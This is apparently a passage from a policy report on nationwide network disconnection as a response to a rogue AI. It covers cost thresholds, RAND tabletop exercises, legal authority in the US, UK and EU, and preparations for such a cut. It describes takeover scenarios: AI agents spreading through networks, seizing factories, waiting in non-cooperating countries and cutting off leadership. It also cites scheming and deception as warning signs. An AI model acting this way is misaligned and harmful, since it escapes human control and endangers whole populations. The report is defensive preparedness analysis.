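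A catastrophe would also kill people. At the same value per life, the deaths of all eight billion people would cost about $100,000 trillion, which would lower the threshold to roughly one chance in 16,000. A government that followed this threshold would disconnect after almost any alarming report. Expected costs are a poor guide when the stakes are this large and the probabilities this uncertain. Gruetzemacher demands extremely high confidence before a Class 2 shutdown, though he concedes that such confidence may be hard to reach quickly.

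**False alarms** follow from a low threshold. If every warning had a 7% chance of being real and a government always acted, it would disconnect unnecessarily about 14 times for every real threat. Under the formula this breaks even, since 15 cuts at $2 trillion each cost $30 trillion, which is what the one useful cut saves on average. But the public would not accept so many false alarms. After the second, many companies would probably ignore the order, and *d* would fall.

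Governments can also investigate before deciding, an option the formula leaves out. Suppose a week's investigation would settle whether the threat is real, but disconnecting a week later would lower the chance of catastrophe by 25 percentage points instead of 30. Disconnecting now is worth (30*p* − 2) trillion dollars on average. Waiting is worth 23*p* trillion, because the government then pays for disconnection only if the threat is real. The two are equal when *p* is 2/7, or about 29%, so the government should disconnect at once only if *p* is higher than that. It could also isolate the most suspicious organisations during the week, which would make waiting safer.

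Better warning signs would make *p* easier to estimate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven, including scheming, manipulation and deception. These are behaviours of the AI, so they are easier to look for in a laboratory than in a worm that has already spread.

**Countries that refuse to join** would lower *d* for everyone else, because the AI could wait there and return. If refusals reduced *d* from 30 points to 10, the threshold would triple to 20%. A government that counts only its own country's losses also has a reason to hold back. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it counted only a quarter of the catastrophe, its threshold would be 27%, although 7% would be right for the world. A smaller country would have even more reason to let others go first. Gruetzemacher thinks no single nation could manage a widely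 distributed AI without cooperating with other nations or violating their sovereignty. That may be true of eradicating the AI everywhere, but a country that disconnects alone can still clean its own networks and decide whom to reconnect to.

### What happened when officials rehearsed the choice

RAND's exercises put this decision to people who might one day have to make it. Smith and colleagues ran them over two months starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts. In each two-hour session, participants advised the president on an attack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, which had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that nobody was directing the attack, and that AI agents were spreading through the world's networks and had begun to take over factories.

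The participants' advice depended on who they thought was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a move on Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, so they looked for measures that would suit either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

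Participants in all four sessions wanted to shut down machines that might be infected, but doubted that the United States could do it on a large scale. They did not know which systems were in use, which were vulnerable or how to reach the companies that ran them, so they relied on the government's general list of critical sectors. They also asked how much harm their emergency measures would do, but had no estimates. Fear of further attacks made them more willing to accept disruptive measures.

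Two groups discussed what to tell the public, but the participants never agreed. Some wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that people would smash equipment the recovery needed.

These sessions are good evidence of what officials would lack, but less so of what they would decide. In the first half of each session, participants had to recommend a response without knowing who was behind the attack, but they received confirmation within a game week. A real government might have to wait much longer. Real governments also have little guidance. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend a shared definition, regular training, channels for reporting incidents and agreed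 steps for raising the alarm. They also warn that containment may fail if the AI gains control of many resources before anyone detects it.

### Who may order a cut

In the **United States**, section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president the clearest authority to shut down networks. He can close radio stations after proclaiming a national emergency, but there must be a state or threat of war before he can close facilities for wire communication, which would include most of the internet's cables. An AI that no country controls does not fit that wording well, and no president has used the section to shut down the internet, so companies might challenge the order in court. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to disconnect, but not private companies. Under a newer law for the power grid, the energy secretary can give power companies orders for 15 days at a time once the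 president declares a grid security emergency.

The **United Kingdom** has a broader power. Under section 132 of the Communications Act 2003, a minister can have the regulator Ofcom direct a provider to suspend or restrict its network to protect public safety or national security. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 also lets the government make emergency regulations. These lapse within seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days even if they do, so a long rebuild would need repeated renewals. Parliament would have to meet and vote on them without its usual computers.

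The **European Union** cannot order a cut, because national security remains the responsibility of its member states, each of which has its own telecoms and emergency laws. A European cut would therefore take up to 27 national decisions. The AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, which would help against agents that rent such a model but not against copies on captured machines.

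Newer AI laws don't fill this gap. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control appears in California's Senate Bill 53 and in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. These set out what AI developers must do and don't give anyone authority over phone companies.

Governments could settle much of this in advance by specifying who decides, who the deputy is, what evidence is required and when the order expires. The expiry date matters because a government that controls all communications may be tempted to keep that control. Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery partly by whether it restores people's freedom to choose their future, and would consider one that concentrated power inadequate. He also suggests that operators might need a standing instruction to shut down if they can't reach anyone in charge. That would guard against an AI that cut off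 the leadership, but an attacker could trigger a shutdown by cutting the phone lines.

### Preparations that lower the cost most

The cost formula can help compare preparations. In a middle case for the United States, where 35% of output stops, the core returns after 60 days and nearly everything works after 540 days, the cost is about $3.6 trillion.

| Change | New cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the output lost | $1.8 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
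| Halve the time to near-full service | $2.6 trillion | $1.0 trillion |
| Halve the time to a working core | $2.8 trillion | $0.8 trillion |

Helping people keep working while disconnected saves more than speeding up either stage of the rebuild. This result depends partly on assuming that later losses stay proportional to early ones, but it should roughly hold if a shop that can trade offline in the first month can still do so in the sixth. The best preparations are therefore a power grid that can run in isolation, card payments that work offline for months rather than days, and paper procedures that staff have practised, all of which would also help prevent most of the deaths.

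The next measures would shorten the rebuild. Organisations would save time in the slowest stage if they had backups in simple formats and a complete list of their applications, with instructions that outsiders can follow. To restore the core faster, governments would need old copies of central directories, radios for the engineers and a reserve of clean hardware. The participants in RAND's exercises asked for several of these measures, including secure communications, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a detailed plan written before the crisis.

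Much of this preparation is worth buying even if a national disconnection is very unlikely. If the chance of one were one in a thousand each year, halving the output lost would be worth $1.8 billion a year to the United States. The same preparations would also reduce the damage from storms, power failures and ordinary cyberattacks, which adds to their value. Gruetzemacher hopes they might also deter an AI from attempting a takeover, by making the threat of a shutdown more credible. That would require an AI that plans ahead and believes the threat, so it is better to treat deterrence as a possible bonus.

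Preparations across borders are cheap but slow to arrange. In RAND's exercises, every group wanted a private channel to China, set up in advance, for dealing with a rogue AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that a Chinese standards body, TC260, has already adopted for AI the four-stage emergency framework that China uses for natural disasters, accidents and epidemics, although much of the technical detail is still missing. Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that improvising everything in an AI crisis would take too long, and that countries should keep draft commitments ready to adopt without waiting for a comprehensive treaty. Two such drafts would be especially useful. In one, each country would agree to isolate itself on a shared signal. The other would settle what evidence a country must show that its networks are clean before its neighbours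 reconnect.
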